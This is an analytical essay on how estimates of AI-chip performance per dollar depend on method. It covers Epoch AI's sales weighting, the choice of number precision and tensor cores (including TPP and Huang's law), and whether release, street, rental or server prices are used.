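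Companies rarely publish sales by chip, so Epoch AI has to estimate the weights. For Nvidia, its *Methodology* starts from quarterly revenue, splits it between chips using the company's comments to investors, and divides each chip's share by an estimated price to get the number sold. It leaves out gaming GPUs. It sets sales of the L40, a lesser data-center GPU, to zero, which in effect counts the L40 revenue as spending on the H100.

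Nvidia's shipment figures allow a rough check of Epoch AI's model. Nvidia said that by October 2025 it had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100's generation) and 3 million Blackwell GPUs, excluding China. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. If Epoch AI assigned too much revenue to Hopper, the true average for 2025 is somewhat higher than the series shows. The mismatch could also arise because Epoch AI overestimated Blackwell prices or the share of the more powerful versions.

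The estimates for Google and Amazon are weaker. Epoch AI first estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, then cut this to 1.4 million after Amazon published a figure. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, a revised model of TPU sales raised the TPUs' estimated computing capacity by 36 percent and their estimated cost by less than 3 percent. Estimated computing capacity per dollar therefore rose by about a third, only because Epoch AI now assumed that Google had moved to newer TPUs sooner.

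### New chips rather than cheaper ones

A buyer's performance per dollar can rise because the same chip gets cheaper or because a better chip replaces it. Epoch AI's quarterly figures make it possible to separate the two. The formula above gives the average in the last column.

| Quarter | H100's performance per dollar | H100 and H200 share of spending | GB200 and GB300 share of spending | Average of all purchases |
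|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 (Q1) | 0.80 | 48% | 0% | 0.92 |
| Mid-2024 (Q3) | 0.90 | 71% | 0% | 1.03 |
| Mid-2025 (Q2) | 0.99 | 14% | 60% | 1.96 |
| Late 2025 (Q4) | 1.00 | 1% | 79% | 2.32 |

The H100's own figure rose from 0.80 to 1.00 in 2.75 years, or about 8 percent a year. On a logarithmic scale, this is about a fifth of the 49 percent. Most of the H100's gain comes from a fall in its assumed price from $30,000 to $26,000. The rest comes from inflation, since a dollar was worth less by late 2025.

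Other chips gained even less. Epoch AI holds their dollar prices fixed, so their inflation-adjusted price-performance rises only at the rate of inflation, 2 to 3 percent a year. Nearly all of the 49 percent therefore comes from people buying different chips, above all from the move from the H100 to Blackwell. This result is partly due to the method, which leaves out any later price cuts on chips other than the H100 and H200. If the GB200 became cheaper during 2025, true growth was faster and price cuts accounted for more of it.

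Epoch AI suspected in 2022 that researchers were moving from middling GPUs to the best ones already on sale. The shift to the GB200 is different. It is mostly hardware progress, because that chip didn't exist when the series began. Going from the H100 at its early 2023 price to the GB300 in late 2025 is a 2.9-fold gain in price-performance, or 48 percent a year, almost exactly the rate for the average dollar. The series therefore depends heavily on a single change of generation, and its growth was very uneven over the three years.

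This doubling time seems to be so short mainly because performance is measured in TPP, which fully counts tensor cores, rather than because of the weighting. Epoch AI also compares the GB300 with Nvidia's P100 from 2016, without using sales data. After inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much and has roughly 200 times the performance, or about 37 times the performance per dollar. A 37-fold gain in about nine years is a doubling time of 1.7 to 1.8 years. This comparison covers only two chips, but its result doesn't depend on sales weighting.

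Sales restrictions also change the mix of chips. The H20, which gave about a third of the H100's performance per dollar, made up about a tenth of spending from mid-2024 until early 2025 and then disappeared from the data. Its presence lowered the average during that period for reasons unrelated to hardware progress. Excluding it would raise the growth trend only slightly, from 49 to 51 percent a year.

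### Google's and Amazon's chips

The TPU v6e and Trainium2 give far more performance per dollar than any Nvidia chip. In late 2025, the TPU v6e scored 5.9 on Epoch AI's scale and Trainium2 scored 4.4, against 2.3 for the GB300. Part of the gap exists because Epoch AI prices these two chips at what Google and Amazon pay their manufacturing partners, which doesn't include a margin like Nvidia's.

These chips raise the average in every quarter in which they appear. If they take a share s of spending and give r times as much performance per dollar as the rest, they multiply the average by 1 + s(r − 1). As long as s and r stay the same, this factor is constant and does not affect the slope.

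Including other chips seems to have made little difference to the trend so far. The average for only the Nvidia chips that Epoch AI lists separately (the A100, H100 and H200, H20, GB200 and GB300) grows by 48 percent a year. The full average is between 7 and 26 percent higher, depending on the quarter, but rises at almost the same rate. This also reduces the worry that adding chips partway through the series distorted the trend. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* has sales data from 2022 for Nvidia, from 2023 for Google and from 2024 for other designers.

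Removing only Trainium2 and the TPU v6e lowers growth to 40 percent a year, but this figure is misleading because the older TPUs that the v6e replaced remain in the "Other" group. The calculation therefore keeps Google's good-value chips in the early quarters but leaves out many of the good-value chips in the later ones.

The slope would change if the share of custom chips kept rising. The TPU v6e gives about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of the GB300. In a market with only these two chips, an increase in the TPU's share of spending from 5 to 15 percent within a year would raise average performance per dollar by 14 percent, even if neither chip improved. This extra growth would stop once the share stopped rising.

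A change in r would have the same kind of effect. Google's newer TPU v7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak performance and costs Google about $12,000 by Epoch AI's estimate, against $26,000 for an H100. Its performance per dollar is therefore about 5.0 times the H100's, which is lower than the v6e's, so moving to the more powerful chip slightly lowers Google's performance per dollar.

Outside sales of TPUs could further lower r, the measured growth rate. Once Google sells TPUs to customers such as Anthropic, Epoch AI plans to use the average price that all TPU buyers pay. If outside customers pay more than Google does, measured growth will slow while the average price rises, even if the chips and each customer's price stay the same.

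Google's share may already be changing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that their total computing capacity doubled. The effect on the average depends on how much buyers spent on Nvidia's chips in the same months and on what Google and its customers paid for the new TPUs.

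## Which arithmetic is counted: number precision and tensor cores

After choosing the chips, researchers have to choose which of the chips' peak speeds to count. Peak speeds for different kinds of arithmetic have improved at very different rates.

### One chip, many peaks

Nvidia gives specifications for the HGX B300, a board with eight B300 GPUs, and the HGX B200, which has eight of the older B200 GPUs. Dividing a board's totals by eight gives the peaks for a single GPU. For most formats, Nvidia lists only the peak with sparsity, and the dense peak is half that.

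| Arithmetic | Units | B200, dense (TFLOP/s) | B300, dense (TFLOP/s) | B300, with sparsity (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit (FP64) | Either | 37 | 1.25 | – |
| 32-bit (FP32) | General-purpose | 75 | 75 | – |
| TF32 | Tensor cores | 1,125 | 1,125 | 2,250 |
| 16-bit (FP16) | Tensor cores | 2,250 | 2,250 | 4,500 |
| 8-bit (FP8) | Tensor cores | 4,500 | 4,500 | 9,000 |
| 8-bit whole numbers (INT8) | Tensor cores | 4,500 | Under 200 | Under 400 |
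| 4-bit (FP4) | Tensor cores | 9,000 | 13,500 | 18,000 |

Nvidia's tensor cores do 32-bit work in a format called TF32, although Epoch AI points out that it has only 19 bits. The general-purpose units can also do 16-bit arithmetic, but Nvidia's table has no figure for it.

The B300's highest peak, for 4-bit arithmetic with sparsity, is 240 times its ordinary 32-bit peak. At a price of $50,000, for example, the GPU would deliver either 360 or 1.5 GFLOP/s per dollar, depending on which peak is counted. Nvidia uses the higher peak in its headline figure of 144 petaFLOPS (144,000 TFLOP/s) for the DGX B300, a server with eight of these GPUs.

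Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, and sparsity usually doubles it again. On the B300, however, dense 4-bit speed is three times dense 8-bit speed, and sparsity raises the 4-bit speed by only a third.

The measured progress from the B200 to the B300 depends on the number format. Speed didn't change for FP32, TF32, FP16 or FP8. It rose by 50 percent for FP4, fell by 97 percent for FP64 and fell by more than 95 percent for INT8.

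In 2023, Epoch AI compared each AI chip's peak speed in the newer number formats with its 32-bit peak. Among chips that ran faster at lower precision, tensor cores were on average about 5 times as fast with TF32, 8 times with 16-bit numbers, 13 times with INT8 and 18 times with 4-bit whole numbers. The H100 was about 7 times as fast with TF32, 15 times with 16-bit numbers and 30 times with INT8. Lower precision explains only part of the gain, because tensor cores also replace many separate instructions with one matrix instruction and move less data. At the 2.3-year doubling time that Epoch AI found for 32-bit performance, an eightfold gain would take almost seven years.

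The choice of precision can change which chip is the best buy. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX gave the most performance per dollar at 32 bits, but Nvidia's RTX 4090 gave about ten times as much with 4-bit integers.

### Results at each precision

AI Impacts found that the price of computing falls tenfold in 17 years for 32-bit arithmetic, in 10 years for 16-bit arithmetic and in 5 years for 16-bit multiply-adds, the only operation tensor cores perform. The 16-bit series counts only general-purpose units. The multiply-add series includes the same data, because general-purpose units can also do multiply-adds, plus the peak tensor-core performance of GPUs that have tensor cores. Tensor cores are therefore the main reason the tenfold fall takes 5 years in one series and 10 in the other.

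The gap between 17 and 10 years is harder to interpret. The 32-bit series starts in 2011 and the 16-bit series in 2015, so the two figures differ in period as well as precision. AI Impacts also suspected that 16-bit arithmetic was "catching up" as manufacturers devoted more of the chip to it. If so, its faster progress would not reflect greater fundamental improvement.

In 2022, Epoch AI found hardly any difference between doubling times at 32-bit and 16-bit precision. Performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years at 32 bits and every 2.30 years at 16 bits (2.32 in another part of the same study). But the 16-bit estimate is based on 91 GPUs, and its 95 percent interval runs from 1.69 to 3.62 years, equivalent to growth of 51 to 21 percent a year, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two rates are equal.

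Epoch AI doesn't state whether its 16-bit figures include tensor cores. They probably don't, because 16-bit performance in this sample doubled only every 2.9 years, more slowly than 32-bit performance, and a switch to tensor cores should have sped up that growth. Performance per dollar grew faster than performance, so the fitted price of these GPUs fell by about 6 percent a year, perhaps because 16-bit support began on expensive GPUs and then spread to cheaper ones.

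Epoch AI's data cleaning may also have affected the result. It dropped the 16-bit figures of 20 GPUs because they were about one-sixtieth of the 32-bit figures, and it thought they might be errors. But so many GPUs could also have a similar ratio by design. If so, the 16-bit series leaves out GPUs that really were slow at 16 bits.

Epoch AI considered AI Impacts' much faster multiply-add trend unreliable because it follows only the cheapest GPUs at each date, which by Epoch AI's count gives just nine data points. This objection probably concerns launch prices, because the 1.8-year doubling time that Epoch AI quotes seems to come from that series. The street-price series takes one minimum every 30 days for five years, which gives up to about 60 points, but these are far from independent because the same GPU can remain the cheapest for months.

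| Series | Units in the 16-bit figures | Doubling time per dollar (years) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 16-bit | General-purpose | 3.0 |
| AI Impacts, 16-bit multiply-add | Tensor cores where present, otherwise general-purpose | 1.4 |
| Epoch AI 2022 | Not stated, probably general-purpose | 2.3 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, dense | Tensor cores where present, otherwise general-purpose, with 32-bit speed before 2016 | 2.0 |
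| Del Sozzo and colleagues, with sparsity | Same, with the sparse peak where available | 1.7 |

### The joined series

Del Sozzo and colleagues combine different kinds of arithmetic into two continuous series, one 16-bit and one 32-bit, both from 2007 to 2025. For each GPU, they use the highest peak at the chosen precision, regardless of which units deliver it. The table dates each switch in the kind of arithmetic by the first Nvidia generation with the new feature.

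| Period | Source of the 16-bit series | Source of the 32-bit series |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–2015 | General-purpose units at 32 bits | General-purpose units at 32 bits |
| 2016 | General-purpose units at 16 bits | General-purpose units at 32 bits |
| 2017–2019 | Tensor cores at 16 bits | General-purpose units at 32 bits |
| Since 2020 | Tensor cores at 16 bits | Tensor cores with TF32 |

Before 2016, Nvidia's data-center GPUs could only emulate 16-bit arithmetic in software. Del Sozzo and colleagues therefore use the 32-bit peak as the 16-bit speed for those years. They also treat TF32 as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so the precision changes within the 32-bit series too.

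Counting sparsity from 2020 onward raises the growth of performance per dollar in the 16-bit series from 41 to 50 percent a year, which shortens the doubling time from 2.0 to 1.7 years. In the 32-bit series, growth rises from 31 to 40 percent a year and the doubling time shortens from 2.5 to 2.1 years.

The difference between 41 and 31 percent a year overstates 16-bit progress's lead over 32-bit. It compounds to a factor of 3.5 over 18 years, but the two series start from the same number in 2007, and the B300's dense 16-bit peak is only twice its TF32 peak. Part of the difference arises because tensor cores raised the 16-bit series three years before they raised the 32-bit series. Those years affect the fitted slopes even though the 32-bit series later caught up most of the way.

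### How a one-time jump becomes apparent growth

A log-linear fit assumes a constant growth rate, so it turns a sudden jump into extra growth in every year. The least-squares formula gives the size of this effect. Suppose the chips are evenly spaced over L years, and price-performance jumps by a factor J after a fraction f of the period.

1. The slope equals the covariance of time and log price-performance, divided by the variance of time. Adding a jump to the data therefore adds the jump's own slope to the fit.
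2. The variance of evenly spaced dates is L²/12.
3. A share 1 − f of the chips comes after the jump. Their average date is fL/2 later than the average date of all chips. The covariance of time and the jump is therefore ln J × (1 − f) × fL/2.
4. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the result:

added slope = 6f(1 − f) × ln J / L

An eightfold jump in the middle of 18 years adds 6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 2.079 / 18 = 0.173 to the slope, which is 19 percent growth a year, or one doubling every 4 years. An eightfold jump is three doublings, which would be one every 6 years if spread evenly over the 18 years. The fitted line exaggerates the jump because it tilts to pass from the low early points to the high later ones.

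If price-performance also doubles every 2.5 years apart from the jump, the two slopes add, and the measured doubling time is 1.5 years. The jump adds most to the slope when it falls in the middle of the period. If the same jump came a tenth of the way through, it would add only one doubling every 11 years. Halving the period doubles the jump's effect, and starting the series after the jump removes that effect.

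This formula can explain the difference between AI Impacts' two 16-bit series. The multiply-add series grows by 0.222 orders of magnitude a year and the general-purpose series by 0.100. AI Impacts noticed that certain GPUs with tensor cores improved multiply-adds per dollar by about half an order of magnitude. In a five-year series, a jump of that size between late 2017 and late 2018 adds 0.11 to 0.15 orders of magnitude a year. That one jump is enough to explain the whole gap of 0.122, so AI Impacts' fastest doubling time is weak evidence of how quickly 16-bit computing would keep getting cheaper.

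Sparsity provides a test of the formula, because it is a twofold jump with a known date. For a jump in 2020, 13 years into an 18-year series, the formula gives an added slope of 0.046. The actual difference in the results of Del Sozzo and colleagues is 0.061. The formula falls short because their GPUs aren't evenly spaced. The generations since 2020 supply 34 of the 82 model names on their list, and this bunching gives the later level more influence. For uneven dates, the general version is

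added slope = ln J × p(1 − p) × D / V

where p is the share of chips after the jump, D is the difference between the average dates after and before it, and V is the variance of all the dates.

### Joining or separating the units

Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that general-purpose units and tensor cores belong in one series because they compete for space on the chip. Makers can shrink one to enlarge the other. The B300, for example, has far less 64-bit performance than the B200 but more 4-bit performance. A study that tracks each type of unit separately can miss progress that comes from moving chip area between them. AI Impacts made a similar point in 2020, suggesting that 16-bit computing could be much cheaper on a chip that did nothing else.

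Epoch AI keeps general-purpose units and tensor cores separate. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, reports that 16-bit performance rose by 36 percent a year and treats the gains from tensor cores and new number formats as additional. This matters because users can move from general-purpose units to tensor cores only once. A series that combines the two includes the gain from that move in its yearly growth rate, and extrapolating that rate assumes that similar moves will keep happening.

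Most of the disagreement about raw performance seems to come from whether tensor cores are counted. At 16 bits, Del Sozzo and colleagues found growth of 62 percent a year, against Rahman's 36 percent, a gap of 0.177 in the annual natural-log growth rate. Epoch AI measured an average eightfold gain from 16-bit tensor cores. A jump of that size in 2017 would add 0.171 to the annual rate of an 18-year series. At 32 bits, Epoch AI's average fivefold gain for TF32, placed in 2020, accounts for about two thirds of the gap. These figures are rough because chips are unevenly spaced in time and the gain from tensor cores varies between them.

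Nvidia's first data-center GPU, the C870, had a 32-bit peak of 0.35 TFLOP/s in 2007. The general-purpose units in its latest, the B300, reach 75 TFLOP/s, a 214-fold rise, or 35 percent a year. In 2022, Epoch AI found the same rate for 470 GPUs of all kinds. With TF32 on tensor cores, the B300 reaches 1,125 TFLOP/s, and the growth rate becomes 57 percent a year. This comparison also suggests that Nvidia's data-center GPUs stand out because of their tensor cores, and that the choice of chips matters much less for raw 32-bit performance.

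Subtracting the same two jumps from the per-dollar results leaves growth of about 19 percent a year at 16 bits and 18 percent at 32 bits, with doubling times of about 4 years. These figures understate hardware progress. Buyers probably paid more for GPUs because they had tensor cores, and the subtraction removes the extra performance but not the higher prices.

Tensor cores also kept improving after 2017, so treating them as a single jump in that year misses part of their contribution. Their 16-bit arithmetic was about 15 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the H100, released in 2022, and 30 times as fast on the B300, released in 2025. Over those three years, 16-bit tensor-core performance rose by about 31 percent a year, while ordinary 32-bit performance barely grew.

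Even so, makers can gain only so much by moving area to tensor cores. If other units still took up a fifth of a chip's arithmetic area, for example, giving that fifth to tensor cores would make room for only 25 percent more of them. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trends they found will continue, because lower precision and multi-chip packages are short-term solutions whose returns may soon shrink.

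The joined series is the better measure of how much more AI computing a dollar bought in 2025 than in 2007, since AI developers did move to tensor cores. A forecast needs a separate tensor-core series that starts after the switch and is long enough to show a trend. In 2023, Epoch AI had 16-bit tensor-core figures for only eight chips and gave no trend for them. Extrapolating the full 41 percent a year assumes that the gains from moving to tensor cores will recur, but that move can't be repeated.

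### Total Processing Performance

Total Processing Performance (TPP) corrects for bit width. The US Bureau of Industry and Security uses it to decide which AI chips need an export license. As Del Sozzo and colleagues explain, the formula is

TPP = 2 × multiply-adds per second (in trillions) × bit width

The factor of 2 counts each multiply-add as two operations. The rule excludes sparsity and, for a chip with several precisions, uses the highest TPP. If a chip runs twice as fast at half the bit length, its TPP is the same at both precisions. For example, the H100 has a TPP of 990 × 16 = 15,840 at 16 bits and 1,980 × 8 = 15,840 at 8 bits.

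TPP still counts the full gain from tensor cores. The B300's general-purpose units have a TPP of 75 × 32 = 2,400, and its tensor cores have a TPP of 36,000 at 16 bits. A TPP series that starts before 2017 therefore contains the same jump as the joined series.

TPP also includes any speed gain beyond the usual doubling when the number of bits is halved. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the B300's 4-bit speed at about 3.1 times its 8-bit speed, using a rounded 14,000 TFLOP/s. Nvidia's totals for the eight-GPU board give exactly 3 times. The B300's TPP is thus 54,000 at 4 bits, compared with 36,000 at 8 or 16 bits. The B200's is 36,000 at all three precisions. By TPP, the B300 is 50 percent better than the B200, although the two have the same peak speeds at 8 and 16 bits.

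The choice of precision also affects policy comparisons. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the B300 has 3.54 times the TPP of the H200, the best Nvidia GPU that the United States lets approved foreign customers buy. At 8 bits, the ratio would be 2.3.

Number precision also matters for Epoch AI's 2026 doubling time of 1.7 years. Epoch AI gives the GB300 roughly 200 times the performance of the P100, whose TPP is 304 (19 TFLOP/s × 16 bits). This implies a TPP of about 61,000 for the GB300, which matches the 4-bit peak of 15,000 TFLOP/s that Nvidia lists for its GPU, Blackwell Ultra. The 8-bit peak of 5,000 TFLOP/s would give a TPP of 40,000. Performance per dollar would then have risen 1.9-fold from the H100 in early 2023 to the GB300 in late 2025, instead of 2.9-fold, or 27 percent a year instead of 48.

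Whether the extra 4-bit speed is real progress depends on how the buyer uses the GPU. Nvidia's 4-bit format stores numbers in blocks of 16 that share an 8-bit scaling factor, so each number takes about 4.5 bits. Nvidia says accuracy is nearly as good as with 8 bits, often within about 1 percent, and presents the format as suited to inference (running finished models). A company that mainly runs models may get the full benefit. For training at 8 or 16 bits, the B300 is slower than its 4-bit peak suggests.

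The next generation makes this choice more important. Nvidia's preliminary specifications for Rubin, the successor to Blackwell Ultra, list dense peaks of 17,500 TFLOP/s at 8 bits and 4,000 at 16 bits, which give TPPs of 140,000 and 64,000. Rubin is 3.9 times as fast as the B300 at 8 bits but only 1.8 times as fast at 16 bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues left 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic out of their study because those speeds usually rise in proportion to 16-bit speed. If Rubin's figures hold, readers can no longer infer 8-bit progress from a 16-bit trend.

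### Huang's law

Huang's law uses each Nvidia generation's peak at the lowest precision available, without correcting for bit width. Its 2024 version goes from 19 TFLOP/s for the P100 in 2016 to 20,000 TFLOP/s for the B200 in 2024, a 1,053-fold rise in eight years. The natural logarithm of 1,053 is 6.96, so the doubling time is 8 × 0.693 / 6.96 = 0.80 years, or 138 percent growth a year.

The starting point throughout the table is the P100's 16-bit peak, and only the B200 figure changes. The B200's 16-bit peak is half its 8-bit peak.

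| B200 figure | TFLOP/s | Gain over the P100 | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit with sparsity (Huang's law) | 20,000 | 1,053-fold | 0.80 |
| 4-bit, dense | 10,000 | 526-fold | 0.88 |
| 8-bit, dense | 5,000 | 263-fold | 1.00 |
| 16-bit, dense | 2,500 | 132-fold | 1.14 |

Lower precision and sparsity together contribute a factor of eight. Without them, the doubling time is 1.14 years, close to the 1.08 years implied by Huang's original claim. Nearly all of the apparent acceleration between the two versions therefore comes from the change in arithmetic.

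Much of the remaining 132-fold gain comes from tensor cores, which the P100 lacked. The P100's ordinary 32-bit peak would be about 9.5 TFLOP/s, half its 16-bit peak, while the B200's is 75 TFLOP/s. This eightfold gain over eight years gives a doubling time of about 2.7 years.

Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it questionable to combine precisions in this way even when measuring past progress. They call it plainly wrong for predictions, because bit widths can't keep shrinking. From 4 bits, chipmakers could halve the width only twice, which would leave a single bit.

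## Which price is used: launch prices, later prices and server costs

AMD's Radeon HD 5850 cost $259 at release and $185 in March 2011. The price drop alone raised the card's performance per dollar by 40 percent. Street prices reflect this gain, as well as any later price rise, but release prices do not.

### Release prices and street prices

AI Impacts calculated the trend using both release prices and street prices. It took release prices from Wikipedia's lists of GPUs and from web searches for popular models, and suspected that it had missed many. Its street prices came from Passmark, a benchmarking site, with an average of about one price per GPU per month over nine years. These prices were irregularly spaced, and AI Impacts couldn't tell whether Passmark checked prices irregularly or listed only large changes. If it listed only large changes, periods of rapid price change would count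 too heavily.

For 32-bit arithmetic, AI Impacts removed the cheapest 5 percent of street prices in each ten-day period, or about six prices on average.

| Arithmetic | Tenfold time, release prices (years) | Tenfold time, street prices (years) | Difference in slope (orders of magnitude per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 12.5 | 17 | 0.021 |
| 32-bit, release prices from 2011 only | 13.5 | 17 | 0.015 |
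| 16-bit | 8 | 10 | 0.025 |
| 16-bit multiply-add | 4 | 4.5 | 0.028 |

Measured by slope, the 32-bit gap is the smallest of the three. It looks larger when measured by the time taken for a tenfold improvement, because that measure exaggerates differences between slow trends. AI Impacts treated the gap as an exception to otherwise similar results, since starting both 32-bit series in 2011 only moves the release-price figure from 12.5 to 13.5 years.

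AI Impacts preferred street prices because release prices don't reflect older GPUs getting cheaper. Street prices show slower progress than release prices in all three comparisons, although by that reasoning they should show faster progress.

### When later prices change the trend

Suppose a GPU's street price is its release price minus a discount d, so a 30 percent discount means d = 0.3. Then

ln y(street) = ln y(release) − ln(1 − d)

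If d is the same at every date, it acts like any constant factor: a steady 30 percent discount raises every point by 0.357 on the logarithmic scale but leaves the slope unchanged. The slope changes only if the discount grows or shrinks. If it goes from d₀ to d₁ over L years, at a steady rate on the logarithmic scale, the change is

added slope = [ln(1 − d₀) − ln(1 − d₁)] / L

For example, suppose price-performance doubles every 2.5 years at release prices. If the street discount grows from 10 to 40 percent over ten years, price-performance doubles every 2.2 years at street prices. If the discount shrinks from 40 to 10 percent instead, it doubles every 2.9 years.

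Discounts usually grow as a chip ages, but this alone doesn't affect the trend. If every chip loses 10 percent of its price each year and the average chip on sale is always two years old, the typical discount is always 19 percent. The trend changes if the average age of chips on sale changes, or if the discount at a given age grows or shrinks.

A shrinking discount from release prices to street prices could explain AI Impacts' result. At the start of 2011, the best release price was 13.5 cents per GFLOP/s, and the best street price was about 10 cents, or 26 percent less. (AI Impacts gives both figures in dollars per FLOP/s, but they fit its other results only as dollars per million FLOP/s.) The best street price was for the Radeon HD 5850. AI Impacts checked that the card had consistently sold below $200, so the low price wasn't a data error.

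Tenfold times of 13.5 and 17 years differ by 0.035 per year in natural-log slope, which adds up to 0.31 over nearly nine years. A street-price discount that shrank from 27 percent to zero would produce this difference, and the discount in 2011 was almost that large. The street-price trend shows less improvement because it started from a lower price.

Part of the discount probably disappeared in 2017, when street prices per FLOP/s rose. AI Impacts attributed the rise to demand from cryptocurrency miners because its timing matched reports of rising GPU prices. The 32-bit tenfold time at street prices is 16 years for 2011 to 2016, compared with 17 for the whole period. If prices had risen by 30 percent at the start of 2017 and stayed there, the jump formula from the previous section would give a tenfold time of 22 years. The actual figure of 17 years is consistent with a lasting rise of about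 6 percent, or a larger one that later faded. On these rounded figures, the price rise accounts for about a quarter of the gap between the street-price trend and the matched release-price trend.

### Older AI chips in 2025 and 2026

Prices of older AI chips have recently moved in both directions. *AI Chip Lifespans*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports that rents for Nvidia's H100 had fallen about 70 percent from a peak of over $8 an hour. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that rents then rose, although many people had expected them to keep falling as the more cost-effective Blackwell chips arrived. Demand for running AI models took up the spare capacity, and some customers renewed H100 contracts at the same rate they had signed two or three years earlier.

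How much rents rose depends on which rent a study uses. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers, sellers and cloud companies each month about one-year contracts. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an index of transaction prices with the rates 34 providers advertised. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* gives the list prices of one cloud company, Nebius, for capacity rented on demand.

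| Date | H100 rent per hour | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contracts |
| December 2025 | $2.10 | Market rate from the data company Silicon Data |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contracts |
| September 2026 | $3.85 | Nebius list price, on demand |
| October 2026 | $4.50 | Nebius list price, on demand |
| Mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | Median advertised rate |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | Actual transactions |

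On one-year contracts, the performance that each dollar of rent bought fell by 28 percent in five months, although the chip did not change. Nebius's $4.50 is more than double December's $2.10, but much of the difference comes from comparing a list price with a transaction price rather than from rising rents. Nebius's list price was 64 percent above the transaction index in the same month.

Advertised rental prices can also lag behind the market. Most rentals by value are under privately negotiated contracts of six months or more, according to SemiAnalysis. Providers often leave their on-demand prices unchanged for a long time and adjust them only after contract prices have moved.

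Rents for other chips rose too. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published rental data from Ornn in October 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, the H200, B200, H100 and six-year-old A100 all cost more to rent than in January. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), gave different percentage rises for the same chips. Its smallest and largest rises, 9 and 143 percent, match the figures Asianet Newsable gives for how far rents stood above a depreciation schedule, so one of the two may have misread the data.

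The Ornn data also conflict with the contract prices. iXBT reports that Ornn's H100 rental prices fell to about 23 percent below their January level during the first quarter of 2026, while SemiAnalysis found that prices rose steeply in the same period. Ornn and SemiAnalysis may cover different lengths of rental.

Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks advertised on-demand rents for 17 GPU models, grouped by release date into three groups. From October 2024 to November 2026, the median hourly rent fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for the oldest group but rose from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips released from 2020 to 2023. The median for the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45, partly because the group's membership changed to include the B300, which came out in 2025.

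Evidence on purchase prices is thinner. Philpot, in *Used GPUs for AI*, found that new H100s sold for $25,000 to $40,000 from mid-2024 to early 2026. Used ones reached $50,000 in mid-2024, more than new ones cost, and then fell sharply. Barkr's resale price index compares each GPU model only with itself, so changes in the mix of models sold don't affect it. The index rose from 100 in July 2024 to 118.2 in March 2026, its highest value, which means a dollar bought about 15 percent less performance from the same models on the used market.

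Barkr's rise is hard to reconcile with Philpot's sharp fall, unless other models' prices rose enough to outweigh the H100's fall or the H100's price later recovered. Used-chip prices in general need caution. IntuitionLabs warns in *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026) that the guide's pricing material isn't independently observed transaction data and shouldn't be used to draw conclusions about the whole market.

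Studies that use release prices leave out all these price changes. Studies that use street prices or rental prices include them, and over a short period the changes can outweigh hardware progress. Suppose price-performance doubles every 1.7 years at release prices, and over three years the street price goes from 20 percent below the release price to 10 percent above it. At street prices, the doubling time is 2.3 years. Over ten years, the same change would lengthen it only to about 1.8 years.

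### Chips with no release price

For data-center chips, even the release price is often an estimate. Large customers negotiate bulk deals, some with custom features, so Del Sozzo and colleagues call the launch price "more of a theoretical economic notion". Researchers instead use reported deals, a share of a server's price or the cost of procuring the chip.

For its 2026 estimate, Epoch AI collected reported transaction prices, executives' statements and the value of large orders from around the time each chip began shipping in volume. When it had only a price range, it used the geometric mean (the square root of the lowest price times the highest), so a range of $25,000 to $40,000 becomes about $31,600. In its larger hardware dataset, Epoch AI filled in some missing prices from news coverage and hardware price archives and left others blank.

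Reported prices distort a trend if their bias changes over time. For example, journalists may report prices more often when chips are scarce, which would make chips launched during shortages look too expensive. The trend would then understate progress if the newest chips launched during a shortage, and overstate it if the newest prices came mainly from very large orders with unusually big discounts.

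If buyers paid 10 percent more for the GB200 and GB300 than Epoch AI estimated, price-performance growth in its quarterly figures would fall from 49 to about 45 percent a year. The effect is this large because these chips make up most of the spending at the end of the series and none at the start.

The H100's later price cuts matter much less. Keeping its price at the 2023 level of $30,000 would reduce growth by less than one percentage point, because H100 sales had almost stopped by the time the discount was largest.

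Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for leading data-center hardware instead uses one eighth of the price of an eight-GPU server. That price includes the CPUs, memory and connections that the GPUs need, so it is closer to the cost of a working system. The 2026 estimate uses only the price of the card or module, which is another reason not to compare the two doubling times directly.

If the GPUs make up a share w of the server's price, performance per dollar is w times what it would be at the GPU's own price. As with a discount, only a changing share affects the slope. If it changes steadily on the logarithmic scale from w₀ to w₁ over L years, then

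added slope = (ln w₁ − ln w₀) / L

In a hypothetical example, a GPU costs $10,000 and its share of the rest of the server costs $8,000. Six years later, a new GPU costs $30,000 and its share of the rest costs $12,000. The GPU's price has tripled, but the total has risen only 2.3-fold, from $18,000 to $42,000. If performance per dollar grew by 30 percent a year measured by the GPU's price alone, it would grow by 36 percent a year measured by the total.

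The opposite can happen when other parts get more expensive. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common kinds of memory were heading toward four and five times their year-earlier levels in the first quarter of 2026. It also estimated that server makers raised the prices of AI servers by much more than component costs increased. If the $12,000 in the example doubled, the server-based price would rise by 29 percent even if the GPU's price stayed the same. The effect on a real series depends on the GPUs' share of each server generation's cost.

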